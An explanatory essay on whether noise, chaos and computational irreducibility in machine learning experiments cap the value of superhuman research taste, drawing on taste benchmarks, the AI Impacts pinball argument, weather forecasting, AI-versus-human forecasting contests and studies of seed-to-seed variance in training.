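# Does unpredictability in machine learning experiments limit the value of superhuman research taste?

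## What is research taste, and what would it mean for it to have a ceiling?

Research taste is skill at choosing which experiments to run, designing them and drawing conclusions from them. A machine learning team needs it whenever it has more ideas than experiments it can run, which is nearly always. Suppose a team has 100 ideas for improving a language model, 5 of which would work, and enough computing power for 10 training runs. If the team picks ideas at random, it will more likely than not test none of the good ones. Its hit rate, the share of experiments run that yield a usable improvement, will average 5%. With perfect taste, it would test all five good ideas and reach 50%.

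Some people expect AI systems to become much better than any human at this kind of choice, and AI research to speed up greatly as a result. Others reply that experimental results are too noisy or chaotic for anyone to foresee, so better taste stops helping beyond a certain point. The two groups are often thinking of different kinds of unpredictability and different limits it would impose.

### Experiments and what they cost

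A language model is a very large set of numbers, its parameters, which a training program adjusts step by step until the model predicts text well. In an experiment, researchers change something about that process (the data, the size of the steps, the layout of the network), train a model, and compare its score with that of a model trained without the change.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark that measures research taste, gives a sample problem. The researcher receives about 5 billion tokens (word fragments) of unfiltered web text in nine languages and must choose 500 million of them to train a small model of 33.5 million parameters. The score is the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not seen, averaged over the nine languages. The researcher has 40 hours on a single H100, an Nvidia chip for data centres. The first experiment in the sample gives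 every language an equal share and filters nothing. It uses part of the 40 hours to provide a baseline for judging whether later selections help.

Laboratories with thousands of chips face the same constraint. A gain on a small model may not carry over to a large one, so researchers have to repeat promising experiments at larger scale, which takes more compute. According to *State of play of AI progress*, a sceptical essay in the newsletter Interconnects, all the top laboratories are short of compute and use most of what they have on fairly well-known improvements for the next model. Compute and labour together determine a laboratory's experiment throughput, the number of experiments it can run in a given time.

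Taste is a different skill from coding, though one person often has both. To test taste separately, Jaffe and Sherburn divide the work between two agents. The Researcher, whose taste is under test, describes each experiment in words. A separate Coder writes the program, runs it and reports the result, and the Researcher never sees the code. The Coder does this competently even when the experiment is pointless.

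Mahajan and colleagues (2025) divide taste further in *TastyBench*. Strategic taste is choosing which problem to work on, while tactical taste is designing experiments that distinguish rival hypotheses and interpreting ambiguous results. TasteVal gives every Researcher a fixed problem, so it measures only tactical taste, by how much compute a Researcher saves.

### Why taste matters more as coding gets cheaper

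A laboratory with a good idea has usually had to find someone with the time to implement it, but that is changing quickly. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude models had written more than 80% of the code the company was merging by May 2026. On a standing test in which the model must make a small training program run faster, Claude's speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic says that running an experiment now takes almost no human time, although it still takes compute.

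In TasteVal, an average attempt by a human expert cost $9,123, including salary at $119 an hour, while an average attempt by Claude Opus 5.5, the best model tested, cost $282. Chip time at $2.50 an hour made up at most $100 of either total, which is about 1% of the human's cost and up to about a third of the model's. Compute therefore accounts for a much larger share of an experiment's cost once AI supplies the labour. A laboratory cannot get more compute by writing code faster, so its progress then depends heavily on how much it learns from each experiment.

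Anthropic says humans have an advantage in research taste for now, but it has some evidence that the advantage is shrinking. Its staff collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, given the outcome of each session, rated the model's suggestion above the human's 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026. Because the staff deliberately picked moments when the human had chosen badly, the figures are better evidence of progress between models than of how models compare with people.

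Anthropic also argues that research would keep accelerating even if Claude never acquired good taste, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. That is a fair point about the near term, but it doesn't establish how far the acceleration could go. The results of several models of AI takeoff (the period in which AI systems improve rapidly by doing AI research themselves) are sensitive to how fast taste improves.

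### The ceiling argument

The case against large gains from superhuman taste runs roughly as follows.

1. The outcomes of machine learning experiments are partly unpredictable, for any forecaster whatever.
2. The best human researchers already predict much of what anyone could predict.
3. So taste far better than theirs would add little.

There is little doubt that outcomes are partly unpredictable, since the same experiment run twice can give two different scores. How much of the predictable part the best humans already capture is an empirical question, and "much" could mean a wide range of amounts. The conclusion also relies on an unstated assumption that the value of taste depends only on the accuracy of predictions.

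Anecdotes like the one in *State of play of AI progress* make the argument attractive. The essay says that machine learning research relies on poking around in data, building intuitions and launching large runs on a hunch. Its example comes from Tülu 3, a project to build openly available language models. The team found that a small set of synthetic examples of following instructions also improved the model's mathematics and reasoning. The essay calls this a "lucky find" and says that steady optimisation probably could not have led anyone to it.

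*On the Possibility of a Tastularity* takes the opposing view. It guesses that the very best human researchers have about ten times the taste of those at the 90th percentile, although their brains are almost the same, and it finds no sign that the best are near a limit. On this view, minds that differ from ours more than ours differ from each other should be able to develop much better taste, until they could infer from past experiments most of what they needed to design the next one.

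### Four sources of unpredictability

A researcher can fail to foresee a result for quite different reasons, and it matters a lot which one is at work.

Measurement noise, the most familiar kind of unpredictability, is the difference between one measured result and the average over many repeats of the same experiment. Every training run involves random choices, such as the starting values of the parameters and the order of the documents, and a number called the seed fixes them. Changing the seed changes the result even when nothing else changes. For example, two training runs of the small nine-language model on the same text, one with seed 0 and one with seed 1, might give losses of 3.41 and 3.43. An idea that seems to lower the loss by 0.01 in one run may therefore have had no effect. Using the same seed every time gives (nearly) the same result, but it doesn't remove the noise, because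 that result is still one draw from the range that other seeds would have given.

Good researchers allow for noise. In the TasteVal transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human participants measured the spread between repeated runs in their first experiment, and later threw out any single-run improvement smaller than that spread. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely re-ran an experiment with a different seed. But repeats use up runs that could test other ideas. The noise in an average falls with the square root of the number of runs, so averaging nine runs cuts it to a third. If the team with 100 ideas ran one of them nine times, it would have only one run left for the other 99.

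Noise also limits how accurate forecasts can be. Even a forecaster who knew the true average result of every experiment would make errors, because individual measurements scatter around those averages. The average size of these errors is the noise floor. If repeated runs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02, the noise floor is about 0.016. Jaffe and Sherburn estimated the floor for their experiments by running 24 of them nine times each with fresh seeds. Their estimate is a lower bound, because it leaves out the variation that arises when a Coder turns the same description into slightly different, equally correct programs.

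Chaos is the growth of tiny differences in starting conditions until they change the outcome. A standard example is a double pendulum, one rod hanging from the end of another. If you release it twice from high up, at angles a thousandth of a degree apart, the two motions will match for a while and then diverge. The motion isn't random, but predicting it far ahead requires knowing the starting angle more exactly than any instrument can measure it. If training is chaotic in this sense, part of the variation between seeds comes from chaos, and a researcher who looks only at final scores can't distinguish it from other noise.

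A process is computationally irreducible if no method of finding its outcome takes much less computation than running it. Adding the whole numbers from 1 to a billion one at a time takes about a billion steps, but the formula n(n+1)/2 gives the same answer in a few, so that process is reducible. Now suppose you put a number through a good cryptographic scrambling function, then scramble the result, and so on a billion times. Every step is exact and every repeat gives the same answer, but as far as anyone knows, the only way to find the billionth number is to compute all the ones before it. A training run might be like either example, but more plausibly it is reducible in some respects and irreducible in others.

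A result can also be hard to predict because the researcher lacks relevant knowledge. In the nine-language problem, the pool holds only about 12 million tokens of Zulu, while an equal share of the budget is about 55.5 million, so training will go through the same Zulu text nearly five times. A researcher who doesn't know how repetition affects a small model can only guess at the Zulu loss. For the same experiment, with the same noise, a colleague who has studied repetition can make a decent forecast before training starts.

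Understanding removes only the unpredictability that comes from ignorance. It can help a researcher work around the other kinds, for instance by suggesting an experiment whose effect is large compared with the noise. But reducing the noise itself takes repeated runs, predicting a chaotic system takes more exact knowledge of its starting point, and an irreducible process has to be run to learn its outcome. Researchers in other fields make similar distinctions. *Artificial intelligence and the limits of predictability in medicine* attributes some errors to models too limited to capture complex and sometimes chaotic systems, some to missing data, and some to processes, such as genetic mutation, that may be inherently random. *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) separates inherent randomness from error caused by a lack of knowledge, and says research can in principle eliminate only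 the second.

*On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* also warns that nobody can declare a thing predictable or unpredictable once and for all, especially in open systems that keep changing. Tülu 3's gain in mathematics surprised the people who found it, but we can't tell whether it would have surprised someone who understood why instruction data has such side effects, because ignorance and irreducible luck look the same to the person who is surprised. Noise is the exception, because a team can measure it by running the experiment again.

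### Three ceilings

"Taste has a ceiling" can mean three things, and people often slide from one to another.

A ceiling on research taste can mean a limit on the accuracy of predictions. One such limit is the noise floor, the smallest average error that any forecaster, however intelligent, can expect when predicting the result of a single run. Forecasters' errors might stay well above that floor if nobody can shortcut the process they are predicting, because they would then have to run the experiments to know the true averages.

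A ceiling on research taste can mean a limit on the hit rate, the share of tested ideas that turn out to be good. If only 5 of 100 ideas are good and a researcher can test ten, even perfect foresight cannot raise the hit rate above 50%. This limit comes from the supply of good ideas, not from noise. A high hit rate also doesn't require exact forecasts. To pick the right ten ideas, a researcher needs to know which are likely to beat the others, but can be badly wrong about the size of every gain.

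A ceiling can also mean a limit on how much the models improve for a given amount of experimenting. If gains add up, the total gain is the number of experiments times the hit rate times the average gain per hit. Two teams might each get three hits from ten runs, one with three improvements of 1%, the other with two of 1% and one of 30%. The second team has gained more than ten times as much with the same hit rate.

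A ceiling on one of these quantities need not be a ceiling on the others. The ceiling argument infers a limit on value from a limit on accuracy, so its defenders need to explain why limited accuracy would also limit value.

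## Does chaos limit what a far more intelligent researcher could predict?

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts published several articles arguing that chaos makes some predictions impossible for any intelligence. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, imagine a superintelligence with unlimited computing power and memory, constrained only by the laws of physics. They don't discuss machine learning experiments, but their argument should apply to any experiment whose outcome depends on a chaotic process.

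A task can leave little room above human performance if people already do it almost perfectly or if nobody could ever do it well. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) gives tic-tac-toe as an easy task and pinball as an impossible one. Chess leaves more room, since people play it well but computers play it far better.

Heninger and Johnson use chaos to prove that some tasks, like predicting the path of a pinball, have limits that greater intelligence can't overcome. Uncertainty in a chaotic system grows exponentially, and there is always some error because instruments have finite precision, computers round off numbers, and quantum mechanics rules out exact measurement at the smallest scales.

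### The pinball calculation

AI Impacts analyzes a simplified pinball table. Three round disks, each with a radius R of 2 cm, stand at the corners of a triangle, with gaps L of 5 cm between them. The board is flat and frictionless, and the player wants to keep the ball bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

Imagine two shots that travel in parallel, a tiny distance d apart. They strike the first disk at slightly different points, and because the disk is round, its surface faces a slightly different way at each point. The difference is an angle of at least d/R (in radians). A ball bounces off at the same angle at which it arrives, so the two paths leave the disk at twice that angle to each other, at least 2d/R. By the time they have crossed the gap to the next disk, the distance between them is at least

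L × 2d/R = (2L/R) × d = 5d.

Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least 5, so N bounces multiply it by at least 5^N. Suppose the starting error is 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom. After 8 bounces it has grown to 0.04 mm, and after 11 to about 5 mm. After 12 it is 2.4 cm, which is more than the radius of a disk, so if one shot would hit the centre of the next disk, the other would miss it. Nobody can launch a ball more precisely than this and still predict its path, because fixing its position more exactly makes its velocity less certain. AI Impacts concludes that no intelligence could predict the ball's path between the disks for more than 12 bounces.

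Better instruments don't help much. A player who could place the ball to within 0.1 mm could predict roughly 3 bounces before the error grew to about the size of a disk. With atomic precision, a million times better, the player could predict about 11. Heninger and Johnson call these logarithmic returns, because each extra bounce requires five times the precision. More thinking doesn't help, because the geometry is already easy.

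They conclude from cases like this that some abilities have provable ceilings, and that greater intelligence brings diminishing returns in a system known to be chaotic. If an agent can't improve its predictions, it also can't improve the plans that depend on them.

### What chaos leaves open

Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its path is not. You can't say which disk the ball will hit on its twentieth bounce, but you could estimate what share of balls will escape before their fifth bounce. A researcher comparing two training methods also needs a statistic, the average loss over many seeds. That average may be quite predictable even if the model's final parameters in any one run are not.

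Even the statistics of a chaotic system are not always predictable. In some systems they drift unpredictably, and other systems settle into one of several very different patterns depending on how they started. A training method that succeeded with some seeds and collapsed with others would be an example of the second kind. A researcher could still estimate how often it collapsed, but only by running it repeatedly.

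AI Impacts explains that professional pinball players do well despite the low ceiling on prediction because they avoid the chaotic part of the board. They catch the ball on a flipper, then aim it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers. Engineers can go further and remove chaos from a system, for example by shaking a double pendulum fast enough to hold it upright. Similarly, a researcher can choose settings that keep training stable.

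Frequent correction also helps. AI Impacts notes that people can partly control the weather, for instance by seeding clouds, but would have to adjust their methods daily as uncertainty grew. A researcher with 40 hours of chip time can use each experiment's result to choose the next, and so is in a better position than a forecaster who must commit to a prediction at the start.

A more basic problem is that proving a limit exists doesn't show how close humans are to it. Even in the pinball example, the physical limit is nearly four times as many bounces as a player with 0.1 mm precision could predict. Chaos alone doesn't make planning hopeless, because humans can plan by relying on the world's many regularities. To show that a superintelligence would gain little, you'd have to show that humans have already found nearly all of those regularities, which is hard to reconcile with the discoveries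 they keep making.

AI Impacts concedes much of this in discussing Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman's argument that intelligence matters less for long-term goals than for short-term ones. Their evidence comes from Sweden, where doctors, lawyers and economists have higher measured cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts replies that leaders may need other qualities, such as charisma, and that finding good rules of thumb for a chaotic world is itself difficult. It thinks chaos reduces the benefit of each further increase in intelligence, so the gap between humans and a superintelligence may be smaller than people expect, but it sees no reason to think the gap is close to zero.

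### Weather forecasting

For about sixty years, meteorologists have worked under a supposed limit that chaos sets on how far ahead they can forecast, usually put at two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace that figure to Charney and colleagues, who reported in 1966 that errors in an early model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. At that rate an error grows about sevenfold in two weeks. Edward Lorenz's 1969 work on what became known as the butterfly effect made the limit look fundamental. If errors in small eddies grow fastest and spread to larger weather systems, then each improvement in the detail of measurements extends forecasts by less than the one before. Zhang and colleagues estimated in 2019 that cutting the errors in today's starting measurements to a tenth would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics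 to only about 15 days.

Forecasts up to two weeks ahead have nevertheless kept improving. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), which accompanied a paper in *Nature*, reports that the company's AI model predicts tropical cyclones three days ahead as accurately as earlier models did two days ahead. The comparison covered the tracks, strength and wind extent of storms from 2023 and 2024. At the pace of the last 20 years, such a gain would have taken about a decade. The model's average error in a storm's position three days ahead was around 100 km.

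The model also did well in live use. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that by early September it had predicted the tracks of that year's storms more accurately than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, in both the Atlantic and the Pacific. The Center's forecasters had been using the model since 2025, so access to its predictions wasn't enough for them to match it. When Hurricane Isaias formed in October, conventional models at first predicted it would head towards Louisiana. Google DeepMind's model correctly predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*).

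This gain came from training on nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and the records of nearly 5,000 storms, not from measuring the atmosphere more finely. The model works from data on a grid of 28 km squares, which Google DeepMind describes as 100 times coarser than traditional models need. Google DeepMind says that researchers don't yet fully understand how the model does so well at this resolution. The weather evidently had predictable structure that decades of expert work had missed. The model also deals with chaos statistically, by generating 1,000 possible futures for each storm and estimating how likely each place is to get dangerous winds.

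All of this is consistent with diminishing returns, since the improvement was one day, well inside the two-week horizon. Heninger and Johnson point out that short-range forecasts have improved roughly linearly over time, and guess that exponentially growing computing power has been offsetting an exponentially harder problem. But an extra day can be very valuable to people in a hurricane's path, so we can't judge the value of better forecasts from diminishing returns in accuracy alone.

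Weather may be predictable further ahead than meteorologists thought. Vonich and Hakim adjusted the starting conditions given to GraphCast, an earlier AI weather model, until its forecasts fitted the weather that actually occurred in 2020. Across 732 starting times, this cut the ten-day error by 86% on average. In a smaller set of cases fitted over a longer period, the forecasts kept detectable skill for 33 days, which should not have been possible if no starting conditions could produce a skilful forecast beyond two weeks.

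Nobody can yet forecast this way, because the method requires knowing what the weather did afterwards. Some of the adjustments also compensated for GraphCast's faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same adjusted starting conditions to a second model, Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. So the result is better evidence that the two-week limit is uncertain than that forecasts will soon reach a month. It still shows that the estimates behind a well-known chaos limit can be disputed decades later.

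Model training is in some ways easier to predict than the weather, because a researcher usually needs to know only the final score, whereas a forecaster needs to know where the storm will be. Training pushes every run towards a low loss, so two runs can end with very different parameters and nearly the same loss. Researchers have to measure how much chaos there is in real training runs and how much it affects the score.

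### Computational irreducibility

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, argues in *Can AI Solve Science?* that computational irreducibility would limit prediction even for someone who knew the starting point and the rules exactly. He treats every natural process as a computation. His Principle of Computational Equivalence holds that a predictor's computations can be no more sophisticated than those of the process, so nobody can expect to systematically find the outcome in fewer steps than the process takes. The principle is a conjecture, but if it holds, a superintelligence would face the same limit as a person.

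Wolfram illustrates the problem with a cellular automaton, a row of coloured cells that changes in steps, following a simple rule about neighbouring cells. He trained a neural network with about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples of how the pattern develops, then used it to continue new patterns for 64 steps. Its predictions were good where the pattern was simple, but where the pattern was complicated they were often only roughly right, and small mistakes led to larger ones. We can't infer from one small network what every possible predictor would miss, but the result fits the idea that some parts of a process are much easier to predict than others.

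Wolfram says that every irreducible process also contains infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility", aspects of its behaviour that someone can predict with limited effort. Scientists concentrate on these pockets, and Wolfram expects AI to help find more of them.

If training the small nine-language model is irreducible in its full detail, a superintelligence would need to do roughly as much computing as the training run to work out the final values of all 33.5 million parameters, or the loss to eight decimal places.

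But a researcher choosing between two selections of text only needs to know which will probably do better, and that may be predictable with little compute even if the details are irreducible. If an hour of analysis lets the researcher pick the better of two 20-hour runs four times out of five, it can save a lot of compute. Irreducibility would limit taste only if the questions researchers care about couldn't be predicted without running the experiments, and experienced researchers already predict some of them better than chance.

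### Are trained forecasters already near the limit?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that many tasks have a high "irreducible error", which nobody can avoid because the events are inherently random, and that human performance is already close to that limit. Their two examples are forecasting geopolitical events and persuading people to act against their own interests. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting, particularly teams with simple tools. They add that it is unclear how much to allow for minor human failings, such as giving probabilities that are consistently too high or too low.

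Tests of AI forecasters now bear on this prediction. The forecasting website Metaculus runs a regular contest between professional forecasters and AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the average score per question of a team of leading bots against a team of professionals, where a score below zero means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score against professionals |
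|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The gap in summer 2026 was far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935), and four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. In September 2026, however, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, 2026). Luck helps decide who comes first in a single tournament, so the team averages are better evidence of skill.

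A separate benchmark, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. One ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the benchmark compares improving AI systems with human forecasts from 2024. The institute acknowledges that its statistical adjustment for this gap becomes less reliable over time.

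*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, describes their predictions about forecasting and persuasion as "now-falsified or soon-to-be falsified". For forecasting, "falsified" seems premature. They predicted that AI would not clearly outperform trained humans, and these comparisons show only that it has caught up with them.

Humans and AI would score equally if both had reached the limit of predictability, but also if AI were passing the human level as it improved. Bots gained nearly 20 points in about a year, then their scores barely changed between spring and summer 2026, but two seasons are too few to tell whether they have reached a ceiling or only paused. If scores stayed near the human level for years while the underlying models kept improving, that would be much stronger evidence of a ceiling. Averaging human and AI forecasts would be another test, because the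 average could not beat either one alone if both were at the limit and had the same information.

Market prices don't show where the limit on prediction is either. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined ForecastBench questions for which forecasters received the current market price. None of the 527 forecasters, including the superforecasters and the best AI systems, reliably beat that price. The price may have been close to the best possible forecast, but a forecaster could also match the market's score by copying its price, so similar scores on these questions are weak evidence of how much anyone could have predicted independently.

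All this evidence is limited because nobody can repeat an election under the same conditions. A laboratory can do that with a training run, and so find out how much of a forecaster's error was unavoidable.

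## How noisy and chaotic are machine learning experiments in practice?

Researchers have repeated some training runs thousands of times, changing only the random seed. In other experiments, they have changed a single parameter at the start of training. The resulting models usually have very different parameters, but their scores differ much less. The size of the difference in scores depends on what researchers measure and on the kind of training.

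### How a tiny change spreads through training

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, trained small networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They copied each network at some point in training, changed the copy slightly, and finished training both on the same data in the same order. There was no randomness that could separate the two networks, so any difference at the end came from the change.

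To test whether two trained networks had reached the same solution, researchers blended the networks' parameters in varying proportions and measured the loss of each blend. Blends of near-copies work about as well as the originals, but blends of different solutions do much worse. Changing a single parameter at the very start of training was enough to send the networks to different solutions.

This sensitivity fades quickly. The same changes had much less effect when made 0.5% of the way through training. Halfway through, only changes about a tenth the size of the initial parameters still had an effect. A wider, shallower network and a gentler start to training both reduced the sensitivity at the start, but even together they didn't remove it.

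Training is therefore chaotic in the sense that tiny differences change where it ends up. But Kwok and colleagues looked for exponential growth in the distance between their networks and didn't find it, so nobody can calculate a prediction horizon for training the way AI Impacts did for pinball.

The source of the first difference between runs also seems to matter little. For a language model with 300 million parameters, *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation in final loss of 0.0076 when only the starting parameters varied, 0.0072 when only the order of the data varied, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two sources had contributed independently, varying both should have given about 0.0105. Each figure rests on only five runs, but the pattern is what you'd expect if training amplifies any small difference to roughly the same size.

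Results vary somewhat even with a fixed seed, because chips can add numbers in a different order and round them differently. In *LODESTAR* (2026), a project that trained a model to help choose between answers, repeating a run with the same seed changed the average score by 0.0010. The standard deviation across runs with different seeds was 0.0054.

### The edge between success and failure

Chaos can also determine whether training works at all. In *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, Sohl-Dickstein (2024) trained a two-layer network with 272 parameters. Each layer had its own learning rate, which sets the size of the steps by which training adjusts it. He trained the network with every pair of learning rates on a fine grid and coloured each point by whether the loss converged or diverged.

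The boundary between the two colours was a fractal, meaning that it kept showing new detail as he zoomed in, up to a factor of more than ten billion. Near the boundary, a change in the tenth digit of a learning rate can determine whether training succeeds. The boundary was fractal in all six versions of the experiment, including one that trained on random batches of data, where he had expected the randomness to blur the pattern.

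Fractal boundaries are probably common. *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025) reports fractal-like boundaries in transformers, the type of network behind language models. *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) shows that adding a ripple to very simple loss functions produces fractal boundaries once the ripple is strong enough to create extra dips in the curve.

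A researcher can usually avoid the boundary by choosing a smaller learning rate, but Sohl-Dickstein notes that the best settings typically lie near the edge of instability. *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2026) describes something similar in networks that trained without failing. They learned fastest at about the learning rate where sensitivity to the starting point had spread to nearly every starting point tested, so some chaos may come with efficient training.

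### Do different paths lead to different scores?

The networks in the butterfly experiment reached different solutions, but they were equally good for most purposes. In the standard setting, they classified about 89% of new photographs correctly, with almost no variation between networks.

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, measured this much more precisely by training the same kind of classifier 60,000 times with different seeds. The average accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points. That gap is large for this benchmark, where the two best methods have usually differed by less than one point.

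Jordan split the 10,000 test photographs into two halves to find out whether lucky seeds gave better networks. The runs that scored in the top quarter on the first half did only 0.02 points better than average on the second. Their higher scores came almost entirely from which photographs happened to be in the first half.

Scores vary between runs because each network gets some borderline photographs right or wrong almost as if by separate coin flips. For example, 36.2% of the networks classified one photograph correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two results were independent, 22.0% of the networks would get both right, and 21.8% did. These coin flips don't quite cancel out in a test of limited size. Jordan estimated that with unlimited similar photographs, the standard deviation between runs would be only 0.033 points. The finite test set therefore accounted for about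 95% of the variance in scores, and real differences between networks for about 5%.

For this kind of experiment, a researcher can usually remove most of the noise with a larger test set, which takes far less compute than more training.

- Networks that trained for a sixteenth as long had a standard deviation of 0.56 points, nearly all of it from real differences.
- When Jordan adapted BERT-Large, an older language model, to recognise paraphrases, accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.24 points, and he estimated that 2.08 would remain on an unlimited test. The smaller BERT-Base had a real standard deviation of only 0.21 points.
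- Networks that had learned from photographs differed several times more when tested on sketches.

Doubling the best learning rate also raised the real variance about fivefold. Jordan conjectures that the best learning rate is generally the largest one that doesn't add much real variance, which fits the evidence that good settings lie near an edge.

### Language models

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, studied 50 training runs of language models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Average scores were generally consistent between seeds. The models agreed much less on individual questions, with a level of agreement about halfway between chance and perfect, so two models with the same score often got different questions right.

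In two of the 50 runs, both of the largest model, the loss suddenly spiked and performance dropped. The statistics of these runs' parameters had started to deviate long before their scores fell. But reliably predicting a run's final performance from such statistics required at least 120,000 of its 143,000 steps, so this method would save little compute.

*Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (Madaan, Singh and colleagues, 2024) is probably the largest published study of this kind that reports seed noise for each benchmark. It compares ten models with 7 billion parameters, each trained on 210 billion tokens, that differ only in their starting parameters. The table gives the standard deviation between seeds for some of the benchmarks. The last column is a rough estimate of how many runs of each method a researcher would need to detect a gain of one percentage point.

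| Benchmark | Questions | Standard deviation between seeds (points) | Runs of each method to detect a one-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 10,042 | 0.21 | 1 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 11,313 | 0.45 | 2 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1,165 | 0.80 | 6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 1.11 | 10 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 2.15 | 37 |

Suppose a one-point gain counts as detectable when it is twice its standard error, which must then be half a point. If single runs have a standard deviation of s points, the difference between two averages of n runs has a standard error of s√(2/n). Setting this to half a point gives n = 8s². The same two methods might therefore need one run each or 37 runs each, depending only on the test.

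Results can be less steady at smaller budgets. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that models with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, varied greatly in benchmark accuracy across eight random seeds, even when the data came in the same order. But their HellaSwag scores and their loss on Wikipedia text were relatively stable.

### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers train it further on examples of good answers (fine-tuning) or by rewarding it for good answers (reinforcement learning). These later stages are often noisier.

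*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a fine-tuning project in which researchers initially compared recipes using one run of each. When they repeated a recipe with different seeds, the variance between training runs was about twice the variance from the limited number of test questions. Most error bars include only the variance from test questions. The researchers say they had been reporting differences too small for their measurements to resolve.

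*Why2Speak* (2026) gives a more extreme case. It compares two ways of rewarding a model and measures how strongly the model's actions depend on its stated reasoning. The first method scored +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 on three seeds, and the second scored +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. A researcher who ran each method once could have concluded that the first was better, or that it was harmful.

But reinforcement learning isn't always this unstable. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained models to write programs under three rules for filtering the tests, with three seeds each. The standard deviation across seeds was about 0.7 to 1.0 points for models with 7 billion parameters and at most about 0.5 for models with 32 billion. At the smaller size, the three rules ranked in the same order in every seed.

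Some of the noise arises after training, when the model is tested. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same model can score differently each time it is tested. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models 20 times each on mathematics tests and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points. The variation was largest on two competition exams with only 30 and 40 questions, where one extra correct answer adds about three points. Averaging over many attempts reduces this noise without any more training.

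### Abilities that appear in some seeds and not in others

Averaging over more runs is less helpful when the runs fall into two distinct groups. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds for each network size. The smallest networks all failed. Once the network was big enough, some runs learned a method that worked on longer numbers and others didn't, with few in between.

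The share of successful runs rose gradually as the networks grew. But a researcher who trained only one network of each size could have seen performance jump at some size. With another seed, the jump could have come at a different size, or performance could have improved smoothly. This is one explanation for "emergent" abilities, which seem to appear abruptly as models grow.

The same thing happened with a real language model. Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has about half a billion parameters, reset its last layers to random values, and retrained it with 80 different seeds. The training text mixed news with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, the models split into two groups. One scored near zero because it hadn't learned the answer format, and the other scored at least 25%, which is the score expected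 from guessing. When exam questions made up more than 20%, all 80 models scored around 25% or higher. So did every run of a model three times larger with only 10% exam questions.

Critics of emergence have argued that sudden jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for a nearly correct answer. That can't be the whole explanation here, because the two groups remained when the researchers measured the probability each model assigned to the right answers. But the distribution of training loss across seeds had a single smooth peak, so a researcher watching only the loss would not have seen that the models were splitting into two groups.

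If half of all runs succeed, almost no run scores near the average, and no forecaster can be expected to predict a particular run correctly more than half the time. It is more useful to predict the success rate. Measuring that rate precisely takes many runs, since ten would give a standard error of about 16 percentage points. But a researcher who understands what raises the rate, such as including more exam questions in the data, can move it close to 100% and make the result predictable.

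### The regularity of average loss

The best evidence that training is predictable comes from scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's loss to its size and the amount of training data. The usual form is

L = E + A/p^a + B/d^b,

where p is the number of parameters, d is the number of tokens, and researchers estimate the other five numbers from experiments. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. Such formulas have held over many orders of magnitude, although every run behind them followed its own chaotic path.

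Random variation in loss can be very small. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.0027 across five seeds for a well-tuned 50-million-parameter model trained on 6 billion tokens. That is about a third of the figure for the 300-million-parameter model above, which was trained on only 200 million tokens.

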